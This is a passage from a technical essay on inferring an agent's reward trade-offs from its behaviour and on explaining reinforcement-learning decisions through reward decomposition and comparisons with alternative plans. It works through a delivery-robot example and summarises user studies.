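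Sutton and Barto compare two learning rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, on this task with the same reward function. Both agents explore by taking a random action 10% of the time. The Q-learning agent settles on the path along the edge because it estimates how good each action is assuming it will act perfectly afterwards. The Sarsa agent settles on the safer path because its estimates account for the random actions it will take.

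Beside the cliff, one in four of these random actions leads to a fall, so each step there carries a 2.5% risk, which adds up to about 22% over ten squares. The safer path avoids this risk but takes 4 more steps. An observer who watched the Q-learning agent explore, and assumed that it was competent, would conclude that it will take at most 4/0.22, or about 18, extra steps to avoid a fall. From the Sarsa agent's path, the observer would conclude that it will take at least 18. Both agents have a reward function that penalises a fall as much as 100 steps.

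If the agents stop exploring, neither ever falls, so the Sarsa agent's 4 extra steps have no benefit. An observer might explain those steps with an objective that the reward function doesn't contain, such as keeping away from edges.

### Reward functions that produce the same choices

Even if all four assumptions are true, the robot's choices don't determine its whole reward function. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out what remains uncertain after unlimited data of various kinds. If two reward functions would produce the same data, the observer can't tell which is the true one, and the reward function is only partially identifiable. This is harmless if all the remaining candidates give the same answer to the observer's question. For example, candidates that differ only in the scale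 of their weights give the same exchange rate.

Like rescaling, potential-based shaping never affects which policy is best. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every situation s, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step it has to wait. The delivery robot doesn't discount, so γ = 1. It gains a situation's potential when it arrives and loses the same amount when it leaves, so over a whole trip only the potentials at the start and the end count, and these are the same for every route.

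Shaping can mislead someone who infers an exchange rate from a single step. If the designer gives the situation just after a collision a potential of 200 and every other situation zero, the robot with w = 500 receives −500 + 200 = −300 at the collision step and loses another 200 when it moves on. Someone who looked only at the collision step would put the rate at 300, but over the whole trip a collision still counts as much as 500 minutes.

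Skalse and colleagues also describe S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. At w = 500, the robot's collision penalty averages 20 minutes per trip by the direct route and 5 by the detour. Suppose a designer replaces it with a fixed penalty of 20 minutes for every direct trip and 5 for every detour. The expected penalties stay the same, and so do the robot's choices. An observer can't tell from the robot's routes in this building whether it avoids collisions or only the fixed penalties.

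How much remains uncertain depends on the kind of data:

| Unlimited data of this kind | Changes to the reward function that the data can't reveal |
|---|---|
| The best actions in every situation | Any change that leaves the same actions best |
| Noisy choices, with a known noise parameter | Shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Choices between gambles over whole trips | Scaling, shaping with the same potential at every starting point, and changes that affect only unreachable situations |

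Choices between gambles are the most useful for finding an exchange rate, because any change to the reward function that they fail to reveal leaves the rate the same. They would also reveal the tolls, because a robot that minds only tolls is indifferent between a direct trip with a collision and an equally long trip without one, whereas a robot with w = 500 strongly prefers the safe trip. But this result assumes that the robot is risk-neutral.

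If the observer only asks the robot to rank individual trips, without gambles, the answers contain much less information. For any w above 15, the robot ranks the trips in this order, from best to worst: a safe direct trip, a safe detour, the long way, a direct trip with a collision, and a detour with a collision. Robots with w = 100 and w = 2,000 both give this ranking, but the first goes direct and the second takes the long way.

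The difference between tolls and collision penalties matters once the surroundings change. Suppose a new mirror at a blind corner removes all the risk from the direct route. A robot that penalises collisions at w = 500 will switch to that route, which it now counts as 10 minutes. A robot that penalises tolls still counts the direct route as 30 minutes and the detour as 20, so it stays on the detour. Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger result. If the probabilities of an action's results differ between two environments, a reward function that fits all the behaviour in one can give that action any expected reward in the other.

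This result holds only if the reward can depend on what happens after an action. An observer could avoid the problem by assuming that the robot's reward depends only on minutes and collisions, not tolls. But this assumes that the list of objectives is complete, which the observer can't confirm from the robot's routes.

### When the model of the agent is wrong

Skalse and colleagues' results also assume that the observer has the right model of how the agent chooses. Suppose a robot with w = 500 chooses perfectly, but a faulty sensor hides the entrance to the detour on 40% of its trips. On those trips it compares 30 minutes for the direct route with 25 for the long way, and takes the long way. The observer, who doesn't know about the sensor, fits the noisy-choice model to a log with 60% detours, 40% long ways and no direct trips. In this model, two routes that the robot uses about equally often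 must be about equally good, so the best fit puts w just below 1,000, where the detour and the long way tie. This is almost twice the true rate. A longer log would make the observer more confident but wouldn't improve the estimate.

Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that any practical model of how people act on their preferences will be wrong to some extent. It therefore matters whether a small error in the model causes a small or a large error in the inferred reward. They review experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), who found that wrong models can lead to large errors in the reward, although better models reduced them. They also review work by Freedman and colleagues (2020) on observers who are wrong about which options the agent has, as with the robot that doesn't know about the direct route. That study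 found that the consequences can sometimes be catastrophic.

Researchers have tried to improve the models of the agent in two ways. Evans and colleagues (2016) built in a known human tendency, hyperbolic discounting, which makes people especially impatient about rewards they could have soon. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) instead tried to learn the model from data, but Skalse and Abate note that this approach ran into significant practical difficulties.

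### Telling preferences from mistakes

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can learn without assuming anything about the agent's competence. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and errors. They also suppose that the observer already knows the agent's policy, meaning what it will do in every situation.

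Even then, every possible reward function fits, because for each one there is some planner that would turn it into the observed behaviour. For the robot with w = 500, the possible explanations include these:

- The robot wants short trips without collisions, at a rate of 500 minutes per collision, and it plans perfectly.
- The robot wants long trips with collisions, at the same rate, and it always picks the worst option by that standard.
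- The robot wants nothing, because its reward is always zero, and it follows a fixed list of actions.
- The robot gets a reward of 1 for each action on that list and 0 for any other action, and it always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.

If several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Any such program needs only a short addition to produce the policy as well, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The two explanations that rely on a list of actions come close to this minimum, because a few short operations can construct them from the policy. A reasonable explanation of human behaviour probably needs a longer program, since it must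 also specify how strong each bias is in each situation. Occam's razor would then favour an absurd explanation over the reasonable one. It also can't rule out the reversed explanation, in which the agent wants the opposite and always fails, because the two differ by only two minus signs.

Observing a robot in more environments can show whether it is avoiding tolls or collisions, but not whether it is pursuing its objectives or always acting against them. A robot that always acts against its objectives will do so in every environment, so it will still behave like a robot that pursues the opposite objectives.

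The least certain step is the claim that the reasonable explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this and support it with examples. For instance, an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's biases would have to include many such details. But human behaviour is itself complicated, and if it comes from preferences and biases, the shortest program that reproduces it may have to contain both. The reasonable explanation could then be as simple as any other.

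A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018) also questioned this step but found the authors' reply convincing. Another reviewer pointed out that existing methods reproduce an expert's performance fairly well even though they may not recover the true reward. That is enough to copy the behaviour, but not to identify the trade-off behind it.

One might also object that the argument would apply equally to physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with starting conditions, and an absurd "law" that lists every event would fit the observations too. If Occam's razor works in physics, it isn't obvious why it should fail for preferences. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's authors, points out that if two physical theories make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which one we use. The choice between preferences does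 matter to someone who wants to act on them. A helper who thinks the robot dislikes collisions would clear the corridor, while one who thinks it likes them would put obstacles in its way. *preferences as an instinctive stance* similarly distinguishes attributing preferences to people in order to predict them from doing so in order to satisfy them.

These objections weaken the claim that simplicity favours absurd explanations, but they don't rule out the reversed explanation, which is always about as simple as the reasonable one. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs some assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that observation alone can't supply them. They hope a few such assumptions will be enough.

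The observer can often get such assumptions from a machine's design. If engineers know that the delivery robot's planner compares routes by expected cost, they need to infer only the weights. They know less about a robot that learned its policy, because the policy can depend on the learning rule as well as the reward, as in the cliff-walking task.

### Ways to narrow down the explanations

If the agent is competent and keeps the same reward function, watching it in several environments helps. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Amin and Singh (2016), who showed that an observer who sees the best policy in enough different environments can determine the reward function except for its scale and an added constant. With the mirror at the blind corner, for example, the robot's next trip would show whether it minds collisions or tolls.

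Varying the probabilities can separate the exchange rate from the risk attitude. The cautious robot with w = 90 and the risk-neutral robot with w = 900 behave alike only when the collision probabilities are at most 10%. Suppose a simulator offers a 10-minute route with a collision probability of 0.5 and a 12-minute route with a probability of 0.2. The cautious robot judges each route by its worst 10% of trips, which all include a collision on either route, so it compares 100 minutes with 102 and takes the quicker route. The risk-neutral robot compares 460 minutes with 192 and takes the slower one.

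A guaranteed collision is even more informative, because the robot's attitude to risk doesn't affect its choice. The simulator could offer a 10-minute trip that always ends in a collision and a safe trip whose length the observer can adjust. A robot with w = 90 is indifferent between them when the safe trip takes 100 minutes, and a robot with w = 900 is indifferent when it takes 910 minutes. Once the observer knows w, they can infer how the robot treats risk from its choices between uncertain options.

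This works only if the robot knows the probabilities. A robot that overestimates every risk tenfold, capped at 100%, would make the same choices in these tests as the cautious robot. To tell the two apart, the observer has to control what the robot believes, for example by entering the collision probabilities into its map.

With people, even this may not be enough, because many also dislike not knowing the odds. Majumdar and colleagues illustrate this with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn when a red ball wins $10, and also when a black ball does. No single belief about the second urn can explain both choices, because if it has fewer than 50 red balls, it must have more than 50 black ones.

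Majumdar and colleagues developed a method that infers people's weights and risk attitude together, and tested it on ten people in a driving game. Each participant used a joystick to follow another car as closely as possible without passing it. Every two seconds, the leading car randomly kept its normal course, sped up, slowed down or moved to one side. A bar on the screen counted down to its next action. Some participants dropped back before each action and then closed the gap, while others stayed close throughout.

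Just after each choice, the participant knows what the leading car is doing, so risk plays no part. The method uses these moments to estimate the weights on objectives such as staying close, then infers the participant's risk attitude from how they prepare for the next choice. Majumdar and colleagues fitted this model to one minute of each person's driving, predicted the next minute, and compared its predictions with those of a risk-neutral model. The table gives the average error in the predicted distance between the cars.

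| Participant | Model with risk attitude | Risk-neutral model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 9.7 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 8 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 11.6 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 5.7 |

The model with a risk attitude was more accurate for eight of the ten participants, and its error for participant 10 was about 30% lower. The two models were almost equal for participants 6 and 7. The method clearly failed for participant 9, inferring that this person was preparing for almost any outcome. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that it needed more data. Because of this one participant, the average errors over all ten are almost the same, at 5.9 for the model with a risk attitude and 6.0 for the other. Without participant 9, they are 5.2 and 6.0.

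The experiment doesn't separate risk attitude from beliefs, because the participants didn't know the probabilities. The leading car slowed down in only 2.5% of its choices, so a participant had a 47% chance of never seeing it slow down during the practice minute, which contained 30 choices. A participant who dropped back may have disliked risk or thought that the car slowed down often. The inferred weights are also unverified, because better predictions don't prove that the model found the trade-off each person was making. In a later version of the study, Singh and colleagues used a more realistic simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, again with ten participants. They report that allowing for risk attitude improved the predictions significantly, especially when a collision was possible.

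When an observer has to make a decision without collecting more data, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, recommend considering every reward function that fits the data and choosing the option whose worst possible loss is smallest. Suppose an engineer knows only that the robot's rate is between 167 and 1,000 minutes per collision and has to choose its route in another building. The quick route takes 10 minutes with a collision probability of 0.02, and the safe route takes 20 minutes with no collision risk. If the rate is 1,000, the quick route counts as 30 minutes, so choosing it loses 10 minutes compared with the safe route. If the rate is 167, the quick route counts as about 13.3 minutes, so choosing the safe route loses 6.7. The engineer should therefore choose the safe route, because its worst-case loss is smaller.

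The engineer can also use the size of this loss to judge whether more data is worth collecting. But the guarantee holds only if the true rate is within the range. If the robot is the cautious one with w = 90, the range is wrong and so is the calculated maximum loss.

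## Explaining a single decision by splitting its expected reward

A robot with a high collision penalty can behave the same way as one that overestimates how likely collisions are. Someone with access to the robot's program may be able to tell the two apart by looking up what it expected. Many agents choose actions by comparing Q-values, where an action's Q-value is the expected return from taking it now and following the agent's policy afterwards. For the delivery robot at w = 200, the Q-value is −17 for the detour and −18 for the direct route. These values show that the robot prefers the detour by a margin of 1, but not why.

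*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a racing agent that swerves, either to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle. To separate these reasons, the paper uses reward decomposition, in which the agent keeps a separate Q-value for each objective. The delivery robot would store −15 for time and −2 for collisions on the detour, and −10 and −8 on the direct route. These values add up to the same totals as before, so the robot makes the same choices, but they also show that it accepts 5 more minutes of travel to reduce its expected collision penalty by 6.

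### How the agent learns the separate estimates

In ordinary Q-learning, an agent takes action a in situation s, receives a reward and arrives in a new situation s′. It then moves its estimate for a towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted Q-value of the best action in s′. With reward decomposition, the agent receives a separate reward r_c for each objective c, and keeps a separate estimate Q_c. After each step it does the following:

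1. It adds up its estimates for every action available in s′ and finds the action with the highest total, a⁺.
2. For each objective, it calculates a target: r_c + γ × Q_c(s′, a⁺).
3. It moves each estimate part of the way to its target: new Q_c(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q_c(s, a) + α × target.

Here γ is the discount factor and α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the adjustment. The update for every objective uses the same action a⁺, even if another action would be better for that objective. This is the main difference from the older Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), which Van Seijen and colleagues published in 2017 to speed up learning. In HRA, each estimate uses the action that is best for its own objective.

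To see why this matters, suppose the robot starts in a loading bay, one minute from the junction where the three routes begin. It already has correct estimates for the junction:

| Route | Time | Collisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −10 | −8 | −18 |
| Detour | −15 | −2 | **−17** |
| Long way | −25 | 0 | −25 |

The detour has the highest total, so the targets for driving to the junction are −1 − 15 = −16 for time and −2 for collisions. They add up to −18, which is what the robot will get on average. With HRA, the time estimate follows the direct route and the collision estimate follows the long way. The targets are then −11 and 0, as if there were a route as quick as the direct one and as safe as the long way. Suppose the loading bay also has a lift to a safe route that takes 14 minutes in total, for a reward of −14. A robot trained with HRA would ignore the lift because its estimate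 for driving to the junction is higher, at −11. It would then take the detour and get −18 on average.

A third method, drSARSA, learns in the same way as the Sarsa agent in the cliff-walking task, so its estimates are correct only for an agent that still explores. An explanation based on them could include a risk that the trained agent no longer faces. Exploring less during training doesn't solve this, because to learn what an action leads to, the agent has to try it, even if it would normally reject it.

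Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that under their own rule, each estimate converges to the correct value for its objective under the best overall policy. The proof applies to agents that store their estimates in a table, try every action in every situation infinitely often and reduce α at a suitable rate. This proof is harder than the usual one for Q-learning because a⁺ can change during learning. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, which most current agents use.

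### Waiting below the treasure

The experiments tested the methods with neural networks in a small grid world where the correct values could be calculated. An agent gains 10 points for collecting gold bars and 15 for reaching the better of two treasure chests, and loses 10 for falling off a cliff. Reaching treasure or a cliff ends the run. The networks trained with the new rule and with drSARSA learned the best policy, and their separate estimates were almost exactly right. The HRA network failed. In the square directly below the treasure, its agent kept moving right into a wall until the run ended, instead of moving up.

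The separate estimates show why. The agent expected about the same treasure reward whichever way it moved, but it also expected gold if it did anything other than collect the treasure. Its gold estimate was based on going for the gold next, while its treasure estimate was based on going for the treasure next. The experiment used a discount factor of 0.99, so waiting one step reduces the treasure's value from 15 to 14.85. Any expected gold worth more than 0.15 points therefore makes waiting look better, and the agent faces the same choice at every step.

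HRA also failed in Lunar Lander, a simulation of landing a spacecraft. Its estimates showed that the agent left the engines off and crashed to avoid penalties for fuel, speed and instability. The learning rule caused this behaviour, even though the reward function deducted 100 points for a crash. Someone who saw only the behaviour might mistake it for a trade-off that put saving fuel above landing safely.

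### From estimates to reasons

To explain why an agent prefers action a to action b, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract one set of estimates from the other:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a) − Q_c(s, b).

They call this list a reward difference explanation (RDX). A positive number is a reason for choosing *a*, and a negative number is a reason against it.

Suppose the delivery robot has four objectives. In this version of the building, the direct route passes two private offices, each of which counts as 1 minute, and the detour passes none. The detour uses slightly more battery. At w = 200 the estimates, in minutes, are:

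| Objective | Detour | Direct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | −2 | −8 | +6 |
| Intrusion | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Time | −15 | −10 | −5 |
| Battery | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Total | −18.5 | −21 | +2.5 |

Four differences are easy to read, but some agents have many more objectives. The reward function for an agent that played the computer game Dota 2, for instance, had over ten. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), which keeps only the most important reasons. It has two parts. Let d be the sum of all the disadvantages of a, ignoring their minus signs. Then

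MSX⁺ = the smallest set of advantages whose sum is greater than d.

In the example, d = 5 + 0.5 = 5.5. The collision advantage alone is 6, which exceeds d, so MSX⁺ contains only collisions.

The second part lists the disadvantages that make all the reasons in MSX⁺ necessary. Let v be the sum of the advantages in MSX⁺ without the smallest one. Then

MSX⁻ = the smallest set of disadvantages whose sum is greater than v.

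MSX⁺ contains only one advantage, so v is zero and any single disadvantage would be enough. The rule for ties is to choose the largest disadvantage, which is time. The short explanation is therefore that the robot takes the detour because the lower collision risk outweighs the extra time.

The second part is more informative at w = 150. The collision advantage falls to 4.5, which no longer outweighs the total disadvantage of 5.5, so MSX⁺ must also include intrusion. Without intrusion, v is 4.5, and the time disadvantage of 5 exceeds it, which shows why the collision advantage alone isn't enough. The robot takes the detour in both cases, but below w = 183 the explanation needs two reasons instead of one.

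An RDX doesn't give the exchange rate directly. The +6 for collisions is the weight multiplied by the expected reduction in collisions, so it could come from a weight of 200 and a reduction of 0.03, or a weight of 100 and a reduction of 0.06. To find the rate, the reader needs the weight or the expected number of collisions. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) keep weights and predictions separate in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* by learning unweighted estimates and multiplying them by the weights afterwards. The delivery robot would then store 0.01 expected collisions for the detour and 0.04 for the direct route, so anyone could check whether an unusual choice came from its weights or its predictions.

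Separate weights also let a designer recalculate the value of the current policy under different weights. The recalculated value doesn't show what the agent would do after retraining. For example, counting only time and collisions, a robot that always takes the detour has a penalty of 35 at w = 2,000. A robot retrained with that weight would take the long way instead, with a penalty of 25.

### Do people understand the agent better?

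*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a bar chart of the separate estimates helps people without technical training. It analysed answers from 127 participants in a study with a simulated highway and 159 in another with the game Pacman. The agents had different priorities. One highway agent, for example, earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for driving in the right-hand lane. For each pair of objectives, participants had to say which one the agent prioritised, or whether it was indifferent.

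Some participants saw bar charts with still images, and others saw short videos without charts. The researchers also varied how they chose the scenes. Half of the participants saw scenes picked at random from the agent's runs, and the other half saw a summary of important moments, where the agent's choice made a large difference to its expected reward.

Participants who saw the bars identified priorities significantly better in both studies. The summaries of important moments helped on their own only in Pacman, and adding them to the bars made no significant difference overall. The summaries may have helped when two priorities were close. For the agent that earned 8 points for speed and 5 for changing lanes, participants who saw the bars were right 55% of the time with important moments and 44% with random scenes. Those who saw only videos were right 26% of the time with important moments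 and 18% with random scenes. The confidence intervals for the 55% and 44% figures are wide and overlap, so the advantage of important moments over random scenes is uncertain.

The study design limits these results in three ways. All the agents learned with HRA, so their bars may not have matched what they would do. Septon and colleagues found that a highway agent trained this way earned about as much reward as an ordinary one, but good performance doesn't guarantee that the separate estimates are correct. In Pacman, the researchers determined each agent's true priorities partly from its Q-values, which favored participants who could see those values. The highway chart had no bar for crashes, even though the agent lost 3 points for each one, so participants could compare speed with lane changes but not with safety.

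The bars also don't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Septon, Amitai and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior*, combined them with videos of these alternatives. At a chosen moment, a simulator makes the agent take its second-best action and then lets it continue as usual. The viewer sees the result next to what the agent really did. The longer paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023), reports two studies with three highway agents. In one, 115 participants each saw one type of explanation, and in the other, 49 participants saw a different type for each agent. The table shows how often participants in each study correctly identified the agent's preference between two objectives.

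| Explanation | Separate groups | Same participants |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of behaviour only | 31% | Not tested |
| Videos of the alternative | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Bars and videos | 64% | 63% |

Combining the two was significantly better than using either alone. It helped most with an agent that preferred the right-hand lane but also changed lanes often, two behaviours that are hard to tell apart. In the study where participants saw every type, they always saw the combination last, so practice may have improved those scores. The other study didn't have this problem and gave almost the same result.

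Participants didn't seem to notice the benefit. In the second study, 53% ranked the combination last and 57% ranked the videos first, although people who saw only videos gave the fewest correct answers. Satisfaction and confidence did not differ significantly. Amitai and colleagues suggest that the combination is mentally tiring. A company that chose an explanation by asking users which they liked would probably pick a less informative one.

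*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, an earlier experiment with a simple strategy game, also favoured a combination. According to Amitai and colleagues, it found a significant improvement over no explanation only when participants saw both reward bars and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect the agent's decision. None of these studies asked participants to estimate an exchange rate. People can know that a robot puts safety before speed without knowing whether it would wait 5 minutes or 500 to avoid a collision.

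### Finding faults during training

Engineers can use the same estimates to find out why an agent isn't learning what they intended. MacGlashan and colleagues extended reward decomposition to agents that choose amounts, such as how hard to fire an engine, rather than picking from a short list of actions. Their first version performed worse than the same agent without decomposition. After two changes to the training method, it performed about as well as that agent across eight simulated tasks.

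They also measure each objective's influence, which is how much the agent's next small adjustment to its action would change if it ignored that objective. An objective can have a large estimate but no influence. If the delivery robot received a fixed penalty of 20 minutes for every trip, the penalty would dominate its estimates for all three routes but wouldn't affect its choice.

In one test, a simulated two-legged robot earned reward for moving forward and lost reward for falling. Early in training, the penalty for falling had much more influence than the reward for progress, and the robot often stood still. MacGlashan and colleagues started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and gradually raised it to its normal value of 1, and the robot made much more progress early in training. An observer who saw only the original robot standing still might have concluded that it would not risk a fall for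 any amount of progress, when it had not yet learned to walk.

They found a different kind of fault in Lunar Lander. The agent mispredicted the landing reward just after touchdown, although its other predictions were accurate. The simulator waited many steps before giving the reward, and nothing the agent could observe changed during that time. Its predictions improved once the researchers let it observe how long it had been still.

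In the same simulation, Juozapaitis and colleagues also found that the agent's decisions near the landing pad depended almost entirely on shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning, and hardly at all on the penalty for crashing. This is worrying because potential-based shaping, described in the previous section, adds the same amount to the expected return of every action, so it should cancel out in an RDX. A large difference in shaping rewards therefore means either that they are of another kind, and can change which policy is best, or that the estimates are wrong.

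### When the split misleads

Even with a sound learning rule, the agent's estimates can be wrong, and their errors can cancel out. If the delivery robot overestimates the detour's time penalty by 3 minutes and underestimates its collision penalty by the same amount, the total and the choice stay the same but the explanation is wrong. Estimates for a rejected action are especially suspect because the agent has usually tried that action less often.

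Some errors are easy to spot. Juozapaitis et al. and MacGlashan et al. both found agents that expected positive rewards from objectives that can only give penalties. Juozapaitis et al. traced this to the algorithm that adjusted the network, which produced small errors that later updates amplified. MacGlashan et al. forced the crash estimate to stay negative, which made it easier to interpret but didn't improve the agent's performance.

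Finding other errors requires comparing the robot's estimates with real outcomes. At w = 200, the robot should expect a collision penalty of 2 minutes on the detour. An engineer could count the collisions over 1,000 trips, but there would be only about 10, give or take 3. The measured penalty would be uncertain by about 0.6 minutes, so even 1,000 trips would reveal only fairly large errors.

The explanation also depends on how the designer divides up the reward. If the designer combined time and collisions into one objective called "trip quality", the detour would have an advantage of 1 on that objective, and the explanation would no longer show the conflict between speed and safety. If the designer instead split collisions into those with people, furniture and walls, with an advantage of 2 each, the detour would have four equal advantages, including intrusion. Any three would outweigh the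 disadvantages of 5.5, so the MSX would leave one out, chosen by the alphabetical order of their names.

Even when a network learns how to split the reward, researchers still have to choose the number of parts. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) describes a network that divides a single reward into parts. In a grid world with rewards in the four corners, it separated all four corners when the researchers asked for four parts, but grouped them into two pairs when they asked for two. In some runs, one part became zero everywhere.

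A label such as "collisions" also doesn't show what the agent is responding to. The robot that had learned to stay on carpet, for example, might predict fewer collisions wherever it sees carpet. Its RDX would give collisions as the reason for the detour, and a reader couldn't detect the mistake from the numbers. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by also learning which parts of the agent's observations matter for each objective. The method favours small sets of features that overlap as little as possible but are still enough to predict the reward.

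### Agents trained on a single reward

Reward decomposition normally has to be built in from the start. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) points out that designers have to build both the agent and its reward function to support it. An agent trained only on the total reward has a single Q-value for each action, and there is no unique way to split it afterwards. A total of −17 could represent 15 minutes plus a collision risk equivalent to 2 minutes, or 10 minutes plus a risk equivalent to 7.

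Recent reviews still treat the original method as a standard approach. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites six works that combine it with other explanations, and *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) recommends it for agents that control radio networks.

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids retraining by having a language model read the reward function's code and rewrite it to return a separate reward for each objective. A simulator then runs the trained agent forward from the decision being explained, and the system adds up the rewards by objective and by time. Kim and colleagues demonstrated this on an agent that controls two pumps to keep the water in two tanks at set levels. The breakdown showed that the agent first corrected the level in one tank and then worked on both.

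The method needs the original reward code and a reliable simulator. Kim and colleagues report that the system chose the right type of explanation for up to 97.5% of 90 test questions, but they evaluated the explanations only by inspecting examples. A user can at least check that the new rewards add up to the original reward at every step.

The explanation also depends on how the simulator handles chance. For the time dimension, Kim and colleagues follow earlier work that simulated the most probable course of events. The most probable trip by the direct route has no collision, so simulating only that trip would show no safety advantage for the detour. The simulator has to run each route many times to estimate the expected collision penalty.

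Simulation also shows what is likely to happen rather than what the agent expects. For example, the robot from the previous section with w = 100 wrongly believes that the direct route leads to a collision 10% of the time. Its own estimates give the detour an advantage of 9 for collisions and a disadvantage of 5 for time, which explains its choice. An accurate simulator would put the collision advantage at only 3, so the detour would look like a mistake. An engineer could tell from the simulation that something was wrong, but would need the robot's own estimates to see that the cause was a false belief about risk.

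An RDX compares single actions and assumes that the agent returns to its usual policy after the rejected action. This works for the delivery robot, which commits to a route for the whole trip, but a car that changes lanes can change back a second later. When Amitai and colleagues chose moments by the difference in Q-values between actions, the alternative paths were almost identical to the real ones, because the agent quickly corrected the change. Showing what a consistently different strategy would gain and lose requires comparing whole policies. Kim and colleagues' system can simulate either an alternative action held for a set period or a different policy. Users can then compare the rewards on each objective with those of the original policy.

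## Explaining a whole policy by comparing it with rejected alternatives

Someone who asks why the delivery robot took the detour usually wants to know the drawbacks of the other routes. Reward decomposition explains these one action at a time. Sukkerd and colleagues instead compare the robot's whole plan with other plans it could sensibly have chosen, and report the differences in minutes and collisions rather than units of reward.

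### Finding an alternative worth mentioning

Their method is for agents that plan with a known model of their surroundings and minimise a weighted sum of costs. For the delivery robot with w = 500, it works as follows:

1. Calculate the expected totals of the chosen plan. For the detour, these are 15 minutes and 0.01 collisions.
2. Pick one objective and demand an improvement, such as a trip of at most 14 minutes.
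3. Reduce the weight on that objective to a small number, keep the other weights, and search for the cheapest plan that meets the demand. Here only the direct route is fast enough.
4. State what the robot would gain and lose by switching, and that the gain isn't worth the loss.
5. Repeat this for the other objectives. A demand for at most 0.005 expected collisions leads to the long way.

Step 3 can reduce the weight because the demand already guarantees the improvement, so the search can focus on minimizing losses on the other objectives. If no plan can improve an objective, the robot reports that the objective already has its best possible value.

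A fixed sentence pattern turns each comparison into words. For the direct route, the delivery robot would display something like this:

"I could arrive 5 minutes sooner by taking the direct route, but this would raise the expected number of collisions by 0.03. I decided against it because the time saved is not worth the extra collisions."

The comparison with the long way would show that it takes 10 more minutes and has 0.01 fewer expected collisions. From the two comparisons, a user can work out that the exchange rate is between 167 and 1,000 minutes per collision, the same range an observer could infer from the choice itself. To find the exact rate, the user also needs to know how much each objective adds to the total cost, which the method can also show. If 0.01 expected collisions add as much as 5 minutes, one collision counts as 500 minutes.

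The search in step 3 has to rule out plans that choose actions at random. If the robot took the direct route on one trip in five and the detour on the rest, its average trip would take exactly 14 minutes, with a collision probability of 0.016. Standard methods for planning under a limit often return such mixtures. Sukkerd and colleagues exclude them by adding yes-or-no variables that allow only one action in each situation. They argue that a fixed plan is easier to describe and makes more sense for a task the robot carries out once.

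Someone also has to decide how large an improvement to demand. Suppose another route took 14 minutes and had a collision probability of 0.02. Demanding a time of 14 minutes would then produce this route instead of the direct one. The robot would explain that it had declined to save 1 minute because doing so would raise the collision probability by 0.01, which shows only that its rate is at least 100. Sukkerd and colleagues warn that alternatives too close to the chosen plan may not help people understand the trade-off.

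Demanding a large improvement can make the method skip the alternative that matters. Suppose a robot with w = 100 takes the direct route, but the user would accept 300 extra minutes to avoid one collision. If the method demands a plan with no collision risk, it finds the long way. With collision risk converted to minutes at the user's rate, the direct route totals 22 minutes and the long way 25, so the user would approve of the robot's choice. But the explanation omits the detour, which totals only 18 minutes.

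Some demands are impossible to meet, such as a trip of at most 9 minutes. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore suggest treating the demand as a target, with a penalty for missing it, so that the search can still return the direct route. They leave the size of both to whoever applies the method.

### Can people tell whether the plan suits them?

To test their explanations, Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 people online and excluded 7 who gave invalid answers. Each participant received a price list for the three objectives, such as $1 per second of travel, and had to treat it as their own preference. They then saw a map with the robot's proposed route and its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness, and judged whether any available route would suit the price list better. In half of the scenarios, the robot had planned with the same prices and its route was the best, while in the other half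 it had used different prices.

The 49 people in the control group saw only this information. The other 50 also saw one to three alternatives with explanations. Everyone judged three scenarios, which gave 297 answers.

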